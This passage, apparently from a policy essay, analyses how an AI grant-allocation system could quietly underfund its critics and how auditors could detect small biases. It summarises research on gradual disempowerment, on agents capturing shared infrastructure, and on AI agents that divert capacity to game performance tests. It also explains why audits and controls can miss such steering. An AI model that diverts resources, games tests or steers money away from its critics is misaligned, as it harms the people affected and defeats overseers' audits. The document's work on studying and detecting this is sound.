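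The closest cases for the third premise concern politicians, such as Young in Detroit. Deliveroo dropped its ranking while the unions were suing, which suggests that opposition can help remove a system. But this is only one case, and the company may have had other reasons.

The fourth premise is plausible because software is easy to copy. The experiments by Krueger and colleagues support part of it, because copying the most successful programs often favoured those that influenced their own future conditions. But those programs competed in a simulation with a clear score, while governments choose software for many reasons, including price, habit and who the minister is.

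Even if all the premises hold, selection may be very slow. Suppose half of all systems have the tilt, and each year governments scrap 10% of the even-handed systems and 8% of the tilted ones, replacing them with copies of randomly chosen survivors. The tilted share rises from 50% to 61% after 20 years and 75% after 50. If the tilt lowers the yearly risk of replacement only from 10% to 9.9%, which seems more realistic for a 1% shortfall, the share after 50 years is 51%. How far the tilted share rises also depends on copying. If half of all new systems were always even-handed, the share in the first case would never rise above 56%.

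Selection could also favour systems with a different bias. In the ministry's fund, each non-critic gains only about 53 from the critics' losses, which is too little to lobby parliament over. The supplier has much more at stake, as do any organisations whose grants would halve under a different system. Systems that survive because people defend them are therefore more likely to give a lot to a few powerful organisations than to give slightly less to 500 critics. Others might survive by buying off the critics who complain the most.

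The argument is a reason not to judge intent from appearances. Arthur similarly argues that where technologies have increasing returns, people tend to invent reasons why the winner was superior. An auditor who studied only grant systems that had lasted 20 years might find that most of them favoured their defenders, and wrongly conclude that somebody had designed them that way.

### From one ministry to a whole society

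Several writers have raised broader versions of this worry. The best known is "gradual disempowerment", a term Kulveit and colleagues used in 2025. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over more of this, institutions need people less, and people could lose influence without any AI system seizing power. A loss in one area can spread to others, for example when companies that no longer depend on workers use their money to shape the law. In this account, the whole population loses influence, whether or not anyone criticises the systems.

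This is an argument about how institutions work, not a measured trend. Oberman offers his model as a formal version of the argument's central loop, but his results cover one user and one advisor, not a society. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a related scenario and calls it a tail risk, meaning a very bad but probably unlikely outcome. In it, a few AI companies dominate the economy, elites no longer depend on everyone else, and people who can't compete with AI invest less in learning. That decline in learning would make it harder to find people who could replace a grant system, or even understand what was wrong with it.

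Sahoo (2026) adds a simulation in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. Policy myopia means attending to visible crises while neglecting slow problems. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that control information amplify whatever attracts attention, so governments move money and experts from prevention to emergencies. Governments gradually lose the ability to question AI decisions, and the systems' values become outdated but nobody can change them.

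The simulated institutions pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Ways of contesting decisions and guaranteed attention for important problems delay this to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it. These dates depend on Sahoo's assumptions about how fast capacity decays and how hard it is to rebuild, so they are not forecasts. The idea behind them is easier to accept, since an audit office that spends all its time on scandals will never look for a 1% shortfall, which never causes a crisis. Sahoo proposes prevention budgets that can't be spent on emergencies, which would help such an office whether or not the rest of the account is right.

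Governments may also trade with other organisations' agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a danger it calls "substrate capture". Some agents gain a lot of influence over the infrastructure that agents share, such as marketplaces, tool directories and reputation scores, and use of that infrastructure then strengthens their position further. For example, an agent with a good reputation attracts more business, which brings it more ratings and an even better reputation, whatever the quality of its work.

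A procurement agent that relied on reputation scores could keep choosing the same suppliers without anyone deciding to favour them. A new supplier, or a critic's agent with few ratings, would have little chance to prove itself. Agents already write much of the infrastructure they use. Reid and colleagues report that, among tools that agents can reach through a common protocol, the share showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. They also cite experiments in which more capable agents negotiated better deals, but say that nobody has yet observed agents capturing infrastructure at scale. Possible remedies include capping reputation scores or occasionally resetting them, which would be much easier than correcting prices across a whole market.

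The economist Roger Myerson is more concerned with the people who lose their jobs. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Myerson, 2026), he distinguishes "networkers", who process information and could work from home during the pandemic, from "caretakers", who had to be physically present. The twentieth century created many jobs for networkers because motors replaced physical labour and electric communication made mental work more useful. Myerson thinks the large, educated middle class that resulted may have helped democracy spread. AI can do the networkers' work instead of making it more valuable, which would let fewer people direct larger organisations.

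Myerson fears that such a concentration of power could undermine vital political institutions unless societies reinforce their local foundations. He also suggests taxing AI to pay for education, because employers may prefer to invest in machines that can't ask for higher wages. He calls all current predictions of AI's social effects, including his own, informed speculation.

If AI replaces most of the grant officers, analysts and lawyers who read the ministry's files, fewer people inside the government will know enough to object, leak a document or testify in court. Stronger local government could make up for some of that loss. A town council with its own taxes and staff could keep funding a legal-aid office that the ministry had marked down, and would still employ people who knew how to award a grant without the ministry's system.

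## How prices, rival systems and organised opposition push back

Local councils with their own money are one protection against a biased ministry. Market prices, rival funders and angry voters might be others. Any of these could stop a small bias from growing into entrenchment.

### What diverting resources costs an AI agent

An AI agent that diverts a firm's resources gives up the profit they would have earned. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, works out when this cost restrains agents.

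In the model, each firm hands a fixed amount of computing capacity to an agent. The agent splits it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as gaming a performance test. It cares about the firm's profit, but also about a score on the task that is worth nothing to the owner. It diverts the amount of capacity, b, that maximises

m × profit + ψ × log(1 + b / b₀)

Here m is the share of profit the firm can expect to keep, ψ is how much the agent values the score, and b₀ sets how quickly the gain from further diversion shrinks. The agent stops diverting capacity when another unit would reduce expected profit by as much as it adds to the score.

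If every agent diverts more from useful work, firms have less useful AI for their employees to work with, so they want fewer employees. The number of workers is fixed, so wages fall until everyone has a job again. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI more profitable, which gives agents a reason to go back to useful work.

The wage effect is fairly weak in Pinter's first example. If every agent diverts a tenth of its capacity, wages fall by 2.1% and the profit from an extra unit of useful AI rises by 8.8%. But that profit would rise by 7.3% even if wages didn't change, because useful AI has become scarcer.

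Shared risk weakens this restraint. Diversion raises the chance of a loss that hits every firm, for example because one firm's agent damages systems that others use. The loss destroys profit but doesn't lower the score of an agent that has already passed its test. As the risk grows, profit has less influence on the agent's choice, so agents divert more and the risk grows again.

The same economy can therefore end up in either of two stable equilibria, outcomes in which the agents' expectations turn out to be right. In the example, a common loss destroys 99% of output. Agents that expect little diversion divert about 3% of their capacity, and the chance of a loss is about 14%. Agents that expect a lot of diversion see little point in working for profits that will probably vanish, so they divert about 87%, which makes the loss almost certain. A third equilibrium, at 35%, is unstable, so a small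 change in expectations leads away from it.

Pinter chose those numbers to illustrate the mathematics. To get more plausible ones, he asked four AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to consider 10,000 hypothetical software firms over one year and estimate how much agents would divert, how likely a common loss was and how much income would survive it. Each model gave three sets of estimates. The central values in each of the 12 sets produced only one equilibrium. Across the 12 equilibria, agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity, and the chance of a common loss is at most 1.3%.

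This is very weak evidence about real agents. The low diversion comes mostly from the AI models' initial guesses, and shared risk added at most 0.13 percentage points to it. In two of the models' more pessimistic scenarios, the chance of a common loss was about 68% and 83%. Pinter could also produce three equilibria by combining values from the range in a single response. He suggests next estimating the model from data on how much capacity agents actually divert.

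### Why a small bias is cheap

Steering money away from critics also wastes money, though Pinter's model doesn't involve critics. A clinic that is short of money can usually do more with another 1,000 than one that has plenty. Suppose whenever a grant falls by 1%, the value of an extra 1,000 to that organisation rises by 1%. If the ministry cuts all 500 critics' grants by 1% and divides the savings among everyone else, it wastes about 2,600 a year out of a fund of 1 billion. A 10% cut wastes about 280,000, roughly 100 times as much.

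The cost of a bias therefore discourages large cuts far more than small ones. A company that underpaid a critical supplier by 1% would barely see the effect in its accounts, and a ministry has no profits that could fall.

### When a planner sets the prices

A planner who fixed wages would remove part of the restraint in Pinter's model, because wages could no longer fall when agents diverted more. By Pinter's formulas, the extra diversion caused by an increase in shared risk would then be about 2% larger near the low equilibrium in his example, and 17% larger near the high one. A planner could restore that part of the restraint by cutting wages whenever people couldn't find work, as Lange proposed cutting the price of unsold shoes.

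Agents can divert far more capacity when one controller runs them at every firm. An agent at a single firm can't change wages, so it counts the full cost of neglecting useful work. A shared controller can take into account that diverting capacity everywhere lowers the wage bill, which makes up for part of the lost revenue. With the first set of central values from the AI models, separate agents divert about 2% of their capacity. Pinter's formulas imply that a single controller with the same values would divert about 45%.

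But a single controller also bears the whole risk that its diversion creates. With the parameter values that gave two stable equilibria, it would divert nothing, because a common loss would destroy nearly all the profit it cares about. Central control is therefore most dangerous in this model when a common loss seems unlikely or mild, as with a small bias against critics, which would hardly affect the economy's output.

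In these calculations, a market still sets the wages the controller faces. If the controller also set wages and prices, they would no longer be an independent check on it.

### Critics who can go elsewhere

Pinter suggests that firms might also restrain AI agents by switching to a provider whose agents divert less. The economist Albert Hirschman called this kind of response "exit" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), and he called staying and pressing for improvement "voice". For example, parents who dislike a school can move their child or complain to the head teacher.

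Exit protects critics well if they have several independent funders. If the ministry provides a fifth of a clinic's income, a 1% shortfall there costs the clinic only 0.2% overall. Funds with a cut-off are riskier. In the earlier example, 50% of other organisations pass but only 46% of critics do. The table shows how many such funds an organisation would have to apply to, if all of them were biased in this way:

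| Chance of winning at least one grant | Other organisations, unrelated scores | Critics, unrelated scores | Critics, one shared score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 5 | No number is enough |
| 99% | 7 | 8 | No number is enough |
| 99.9% | 10 | 12 | No number is enough |

A critic can make up for the bias with one or two extra applications if the funds' scores are unrelated, but if the funds share a score, its chance of funding stays at 46% however many it tries.

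Real hiring data fall between these extremes. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4.2 million job applications that pymetrics had screened for 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics' models used the results to recommend 58% of them on average. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendations, more than chance would predict. Applicants would have to apply for 25 positions to bring that share below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

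The employers did not all use the same model, which probably helped. Bommasani and colleagues calculated that if every applicant had applied for every position, at least one pymetrics model would have recommended each of them. No one applies for all 1,746 positions, but a critic with enough time might find a funder whose model scores it differently. The study also covers only one company's models, so some rejected applicants may have found work with employers that pymetrics did not serve.

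*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people end up jobless whether or not employers share a model, though probably not the same people. This is because each person takes only one job. A clinic, by contrast, can hold grants from five funds at once, so if the funds share a score, some clinics may get five grants and others none.

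The system may also stay unchanged when people leave it. Hirschman observed that officials might welcome the quiet when dissatisfied parents moved their children to private schools. A research institute that finds a foundation to support it may likewise stop appealing against the ministry's decisions, and a village clinic with no other funder then loses an ally. Hirschman thought the worst case was often one where the most demanding people can leave but their departure does too little harm to force a change. A ministry with a fixed fund loses no money when a critic leaves, because it gives the money to other applicants.

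Outside money can also strengthen opposition, because an institute that has it can afford to sue even if the ministry pays it little. If nobody can leave the system, everyone has a reason to organise. A steep rise in the price of water can bring crowds onto the streets because no one can do without water. But organising is risky when people depend on a single payer that can punish them for it.

### Ministries that can switch suppliers

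The ministry can also use exit, by replacing the system. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that competition between AI systems with different biases can serve a user almost as well as one system that shares the user's aims. The result holds if some weighted average of the systems' aims comes close to the user's own. For example, each drug company might offer doctors an AI that slightly favours its own drugs. If all the companies take part, these preferences cancel out in the average. The condition is easier to meet when the systems on offer are more varied.

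If one grant system gives critics 1% too little and another gives them 2% too much to keep them quiet, an average that counts the first system twice has no bias. But if every system on the market gives critics too little, any average of them will too, however many suppliers there are. All seven models in the résumé experiment marked sceptics down, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

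The user in this argument is also the ministry, not the critic. In one version of the model, the user tests each AI and then signs a contract with the best one. A minister who never checks how the systems treat critics can't choose between them on that basis. One who prefers quiet critics might choose the system most biased against them, so competition would serve the minister at the critics' expense.

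### Voters against data centres

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming that society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Jedlička argues that these scenarios include feedback that makes the harm worse but leave out people who notice it and fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. AI today often threatens skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise, and unions in creative industries have already gone on strike over its use.

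Jedlička accepts that opposition doesn't always succeed. Machine-breaking often had little lasting effect, and a failed uprising can strengthen those in power. People whose livelihoods depend on AI may also organise to defend it. Kulveit and colleagues, whose account is one of the main ones Jedlička criticises, do briefly consider revolt, but they expect security forces with AI to contain it.

American voters have since opposed data centres successfully. On 3 November 2026 the industry lost all but one of 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five communities there, including Piqua and Urbana, banned data centres outright, and four others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. A community in Wisconsin will require voters' approval for any development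 costing more than $450 million. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

The voters objected to harms they could already see or feared they would see soon. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control among their concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years before the vote.

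Public money was also an issue. James Talarico, who won a US Senate seat in Texas, had called for the state to end its sales-tax exemption for data centres, which is projected to cost almost $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, a Texan organiser quoted in Ruddock (2026), *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, says voters understood that the people closing their schools "are also giving billions to data centers".

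These results are good evidence that ordinary people can defeat a rich industry. Opposition may be less widespread than they suggest, because such measures are most likely to reach the ballot where many people already object. Still, Trapnell cites a poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Some of the measures were only advisory. None restricts what AI systems may decide, and a ministry could run its grant system just as well in a data centre elsewhere.

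### Harms that are hard to see

Harms are easier to oppose when people can notice them. People who live near a data centre can hear its generators and may blame it for their electricity bills. But if a clinic that voiced criticism gets 1,053 less than an identical clinic that didn't, it has no evidence of the difference to show. Jedlička concedes that people may recognise some harms only after they are deeply entrenched, as happened with fossil fuels and climate change.

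At first, ignorance of the bias is a bigger obstacle than lack of money. Suppose a lawsuit against the ministry costs 40,000. No critic would sue alone over a yearly loss of 1,053, but 38 critics together lose enough in one year to pay for the case. They would only have to know about the bias and find each other. Good evidence of a small bias could therefore lead people to organise against a harm they hadn't noticed, though it could also frighten some critics into silence.

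Opponents may also remove a bias without finding it. Voters angry about wrongly refused grants, or about the cost of AI in general, could elect a government that scraps the system. But if the replacement system relies on the same model, the bias may return.

Small steering also becomes easier to see as it adds up, which makes it harder for steering to be both hidden and powerful. If the whole shortfall carries over each year, some directors would probably compare notes within a decade or two. A shortfall that settles at 2% might never be noticed, but most critics could survive it.

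In some cases, a small bias could still do serious harm without being noticed. A charity with almost no savings may close after a few years of losses too small for anyone to investigate. In a fund with a cut-off, a critic may lose a whole grant because of the bias and receive the same rejection letter as other unsuccessful applicants.

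## How much data an audit needs to see a small effect

An auditor with all 10,000 grants can average out much of the ordinary variation that hides a 1% shortfall from each director. The smallest bias the auditor can detect depends on the number of critics and on how much grants vary for other reasons.

### The sample-size formula

Suppose an auditor compares the average grants of two groups, each with n organisations. Even under a fair system, the averages will differ a little by luck. The typical size of this chance difference is the standard error:

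standard error = σ × √(2 / n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of grants within each group, after the auditor has adjusted for legitimate differences such as size. By convention, the auditor reports a bias only if the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. This happens in 5% of audits of fair systems, a rate called the significance level.

If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the auditor would find it only half the time, because luck shrinks the measured gap as often as it enlarges it. For an 80% chance of finding it, known as 80% power, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting the gap equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

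n = 2 × 2.8² × (σ / gap)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ / gap)²

Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* derives the formula the same way. *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared* (Lehr, 1992) rounds the 15.7 up to 16 to make the formula easier to remember.

Because the formula squares the gap, finding a gap half as large takes four times as much data. Yes-or-no decisions with an approval rate around 50% have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the numbers are:

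| Gap in approval rates | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |

A large bank or welfare agency could collect 39,000 cases per group fairly quickly. A ministry with 500 critics can't.

### The ministry's 500 critics

Suppose the unexplained variation in the ministry's grants is 20,000 and the shortfall is 1,000, rounded down from 1,053. The auditor would then need about 6,300 critics and the same number of non-critics to detect the shortfall.

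Having 9,500 other organisations to compare against barely makes up for having so few critics. For groups of different sizes, *Sample size and design for continuous outcomes* gives the standard error as √(σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂), which here is about 918. Multiplying this by 2.8 gives the audit's minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference it is likely to find, which is about 2,600. With a million other organisations, it would still be about 2,500.

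An audit of one year's grants would therefore miss the gap of 1,000 about four times in five, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that there is no gap. Any audit that did find the shortfall would overstate it by at least 80%, because the measured gap has to exceed about 1,800 to count as significant.

Pooling several years of grants reduces the effect of luck:

| Years pooled | Minimum detectable effect | Average gap if it stays at 1,000 | Average gap if it grows by 1,000 a year |
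|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,570 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,820 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 1,480 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 1,150 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 7 | 970 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

The auditor would need about seven years of data to find a constant gap, but only three to find one that grows by 1,000 a year.

These figures apply only if the unexplained variation is independent from year to year. Some of it probably persists, because a clinic with an unusually expensive building has that building every year. If a tenth of the variance is permanent, finding the constant gap takes 18 years. If half of it is permanent, no number of years is enough, because the auditor keeps measuring the same 500 critics and their permanent differences don't average out. The auditor could still detect the growing gap after four years by comparing each organisation with its own past.

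### The four-fifths rule

American employers have long used a much cruder rule. Under guidelines from 1978, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), generally treats a hiring test as suspect if one racial, ethnic or sex group passes at less than four-fifths of the rate of the group with the highest pass rate. An auditor might borrow this threshold for critics of an allocation system, though they are not a racial, ethnic or sex group.

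The ministry's system would pass every year. Critics receive about 99% as much as other organisations. In the fund with a cut-off, 46% of critics clear it, compared with 50% of the others, which is a ratio of 92%. Even if the shortfall grew by 1,000 a year, the system would keep passing for nearly two decades, though an ordinary statistical test would probably detect the bias in three years.

A fixed threshold also produces false alarms in small groups. Suppose only 20 critics apply to a fair fund that accepts half of its applicants. There is about a 13% chance that fewer than 40% of the critics will be accepted, by luck alone. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) criticises thresholds like this for treating a group of ten people the same as a group of 10,000.

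The EEOC's guidelines don't rely on the rule of thumb alone. A smaller difference can count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and investigators can look at a longer period when the numbers are small. But the agency is now trying to repeal the guidelines and has sent its proposal to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. Its agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Even if it succeeds, employers could still be liable for unintended discrimination, because Congress wrote that liability into law in 1991. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) predicts that statistical evidence will remain central to such cases.

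### Controls that hide the bias

An auditor can shorten the wait by explaining more of the variation in grants. If σ fell from 20,000 to 10,000, two years of data instead of seven would be enough to find the constant gap. An obvious way is to compare organisations that achieved similar results last year.

But the steering may have caused those results. In an earlier example, a clinic that received 99,000 instead of 100,000 treated 99 patients instead of 100. An auditor who compares it with non-critics that also treated 99 patients will find that they received 99,000 too, and will miss the shortfall. Statisticians would call the number of patients treated a bad control.

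Last year's grant is a bad control for the same reason. If the system cuts critics' grants by a further 1% each year and 90% of the shortfall carries over to the next year, their grants eventually end up 10% too low. An auditor who compares organisations that had equal grants last year would see only the latest 1% cut.

Results from before the ministry adopted the system are safer to use because the system can't have influenced them, and they still help predict grants. But they predict less as they age, and organisations founded after the adoption have none.

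It is harder to decide whether to control for appeals. The ministry's system pays critics less because it predicts they will appeal, so comparing critics and non-critics with the same expected number of appeals might show no bias. That would be the right comparison if appeals were a legitimate reason to pay an organisation less, but statistics can't settle whether they are. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a regulator, together with experts and the people affected, decide who counts as comparable before anyone looks at the outcomes. Otherwise, someone could choose the controls that give the answer they want.

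An audit that leaves out a legitimate difference can make the opposite error and flag a fair system. If many critics worked in a region where rents are low, smaller grants there might look like a penalty for criticism. Jafta and colleagues simulated audits of decisions in cities where outcomes clustered by area for legitimate reasons. Audits that ignored the clustering flagged 15.9% of fair systems, though the target was 5%. Those that used a threshold from another population flagged up to 21%. Calibrating each audit on its own population lowered the rate to between 3.4% and 6.2%, but the audit then detected only 22.4% of unfair systems, compared with 27.4% before.

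### Testing many groups

An auditor who finds no bias against critics as a whole may start looking at smaller groups, such as rural theatres or legal-aid offices that sued. If the system is fair and the auditor tests 20 separate groups at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will appear to be favoured or disfavoured.

Small groups also make biases harder to find. If the auditor divides the 500 critics into 20 groups of 25, the minimum detectable effect for each group is about 11,200, or 11% of an average grant. Some groups are too small to reveal any bias. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a system refuses 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members before an auditor can conclude that the system puts it at a disadvantage, even if the system refuses every member.

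The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 groups, a result must then reach the 0.25% level, and the auditor needs nearly twice as much data to keep the same power.

A less strict method is to limit the share of flags that are false. Cherian and Candès argue in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) that wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly certifying that a system treats it well, so this weaker protection is enough for flagging. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor calculates a p-value for each group, which is the chance that a fair system would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one, and then ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. To keep false flags to 5% of all flags on average, the auditor compares each p-value with 5% times its rank, divided by the number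 of tests. Suppose these are the five smallest of 20:

| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0125 |

The third p-value is the last one below its limit, so the auditor flags the top three groups. Without correction, all five would have looked biased, and the stricter method would have flagged only one. Newer methods still build on this procedure, including those in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) and *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026). The procedure only works if the auditor counts every group tested, including those that showed no sign of bias and were left out of the report.

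### Stopping when a result appears

Rather than wait seven years, the auditor may prefer to test all the data collected so far at the end of each year and stop as soon as a result is significant. Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten yearly tests at the 5% level, an auditor would wrongly accuse a fair system about 19% of the time. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value forever is certain to reject a true hypothesis.

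*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that stays valid no matter when the auditor stops. The auditor starts with one imaginary unit of money and bets against the system's fairness. Suppose the fund uses a cut-off to decide who gets a grant. In each round, the auditor takes one decision about a critic and one about a non-critic, and stakes 10% of the money on the non-critic doing better. If only the non-critic gets a grant, the money grows by 10%. If only the critic does, it shrinks by 10%, and if both get the same answer, it doesn't change. After two wins and a loss, for example, the auditor has 1.1 × 1.1 × 0.9, or about 1.09.

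No betting strategy makes money on average against a fair system. By Ville's inequality, the money then has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the game lasts. The auditor can therefore check the total after every decision and report a bias as soon as it reaches 20.

If 50% of non-critics pass but only 46% of critics do, the auditor wins 27% of rounds and loses 23%. Reaching 20 then takes about 2,000 rounds on average, or four years if each of the 500 critics applies once a year. Small biases are still slow to find with this method, because the time needed grows roughly with (σ/gap)². Its advantage is that the auditor can stop early if the bias is large and keep going if the evidence is unclear.

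Chugg and colleagues tried the betting test on credit, income and health insurance data, adjusting the stakes to earlier results. They compared it with ordinary tests repeated on each new batch of data. The ordinary tests raised far too many false alarms unless they were corrected for repetition, and the corrected tests were usually slower than the betting test. The betting test also remains valid if engineers retrain the system during the audit, as the ministry's engineers do every year, but it may miss a temporary bias.

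*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) extends the idea to credit models. Its monitor takes each month's number of defaults as given and checks only whether the model ranked the right loans as risky, so a recession that raises all defaults doesn't set it off. Zhou and colleagues also extend the idea, letting the auditor choose which cases to examine next as results come in. They sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 cases, but they were looking for kinds of cases in which an AI system performs badly, and 20 cases are too few to reveal a 1% shortfall. They also warn that passing such an audit means little if the auditor's search was weak.

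### 83,000 fictitious job applications

Researchers have measured a small bias spread over thousands of decisions with a very large experiment. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. They applied for up to 125 jobs at each company, with each job in a different county. For each job they sent four pairs of applications, one in each pair with a distinctively Black name and the other with a distinctively white name. They assigned the names at random, so differences in qualifications couldn't explain a consistent gap in employers' responses.

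Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the rate for Black applicants. No single applicant could have noticed this gap, since most applicants of either race were not contacted. An experiment this large can detect an average gap of about 0.8 points, according to the sample-size formula.

The gap varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues singled out 23 companies as discriminating, limiting false discoveries to 5%, so they expect to be right about at least 22 of them. Those 23 companies accounted for nearly 40% of the lost contacts.

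Identifying a company that discriminates is much harder than measuring the average gap across companies. Even with 1,000 applications to one company, the simple formula gives a minimum detectable effect of about 7.6 points, more than three times the average gap. Kline and colleagues did better partly because they compared applications for the same job, which removes differences between jobs. Their method also uses the results from all the companies to judge how likely it is that any one of them discriminates.

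An average can also hide biases that cancel out. Men and women were equally likely to hear back overall, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gap between men and women had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies. Similarly, if some funders' systems underpaid critics and others overpaid them to prevent complaints, an audit that pooled all the funders might find no bias.

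The experiment provides little evidence about AI. The gaps varied little between the outside firms that run companies' hiring websites, so Kline and colleagues think screening algorithms are unlikely to explain the differences between companies. Some applications also mentioned a political club, and J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States* reports no statistically significant difference in contact rates along political lines. Members of a political club aren't necessarily critics of an employer's software, and the experiment was too small to rule out a 1% penalty for either group. Detecting a gap of 1% of the contact rate, or 0.24 percentage points, would take about a million applications, 12 times as many as Kline and colleagues sent.

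## Which audits could find the steering, and what access they need

An auditor who can submit test cases to the ministry's system needs far fewer than Kline and colleagues sent to employers. Two copies of an application differ only where the auditor has changed one, whereas real grants differ for many reasons. But a bias can also work through clinics' past results or other funders, which test cases alone would not reveal.

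### Submitting the same case twice

In the counterfactual probe described earlier, one copy of an application mentions a lawsuit over the AI system and the other a lawsuit over a building permit. Language models give somewhat different answers each time, so the probe has to compare many pairs. If the grant for an identical application varies with a standard deviation of 2,000, about 63 pairs are enough to detect a gap of 1,000. An audit of real grants would need about 6,300 critics to detect the same gap.

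Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, ran probes of this kind on four language models. They invented job candidates, loan applicants and patients, gave each one six names that suggested different combinations of race and sex, and collected 7,909 decisions. In four of the hiring tests, the names consistently shifted scores, by 0.16 to 0.31 of the standard deviation between repeated runs. Candidates with names typical of white men scored lowest. Three of the four models came from one company, and Morla and colleagues don't claim that language models in general behave this way.

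They also corrected a mistake in an earlier draft, which compared the gap between the best- and worst-scoring of the six names with the gap between two runs of the same name. The first gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for substantial bias. But even if the names have no effect, the highest and lowest of six random scores are on average 2.25 times as far apart as two random scores. An auditor who described a critic in six different ways could make the same mistake.

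Trying several descriptions is still sensible, because a grant system might ignore the word "lawsuit" but react to a paragraph about the need for human review. *AI and collusion* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), tells firms that a traditional audit may not be enough for pricing tools that use language models, and suggests stress-testing the wording of prompts.

A probe can't reveal a bias that works through fields the auditor didn't change. In the earlier example, the system had no field for criticism and predicted appeals from whether the applicant had a lawyer. Adding a lawsuit to the application wouldn't change its decision. The auditor could also change the fields for lawyers and past appeals, but would have to think of testing them first.

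Probes also miss bias already in the data. If a critic treated fewer patients because last year's grant was too small, both copies of its application list the lower number, and the auditor finds no gap.

### Replaying past decisions

An auditor could take the 500 critics' real files instead of inventing applicants, replace every critic-related entry with what a typical non-critic's file contains, and run the system again. This shows how much money the entries cost each critic that year. The auditor can also replay one part of the system at a time, which Morla and colleagues call trace replay. If the altered file changes the forecast of appeals but not the forecast of patients, the bias comes from the handling costs.

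The ministry has to prepare for this before anyone complains. It must keep the exact version of the model, the instructions and every file the model read, and copies of any web pages it found. If the supplier replaces its model every few months and deletes the old one, nobody can replay last year's grant decisions.

Replaying a single year reveals only the bias added that year. In the earlier example with 90% persistence, critics are 6.5% short by year 10, but a replay of year 10 would find only the latest 1%. To find the rest, the auditor would have to replay all ten years in order and use evidence from outside the logs to estimate what each clinic would have done with the missing money.

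### Lotteries among near-tied applicants

If a lottery decides which equally good applicants get grants, auditors can measure the money's effect by later comparing winners with losers.

Some research funders already hold such lotteries. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) describes one for small grants in the humanities and social sciences. Since 2022, experts have checked each application against a quality threshold, and a draw among the roughly 60% that pass has decided who gets the money. The European Research Council and the Volkswagen Foundation have used similar draws, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). The paper notes that a draw among everyone above a threshold can fund a weak proposal over a clearly stronger one. A ministry could avoid most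 of this problem by limiting the draw to applicants with nearly equal scores.

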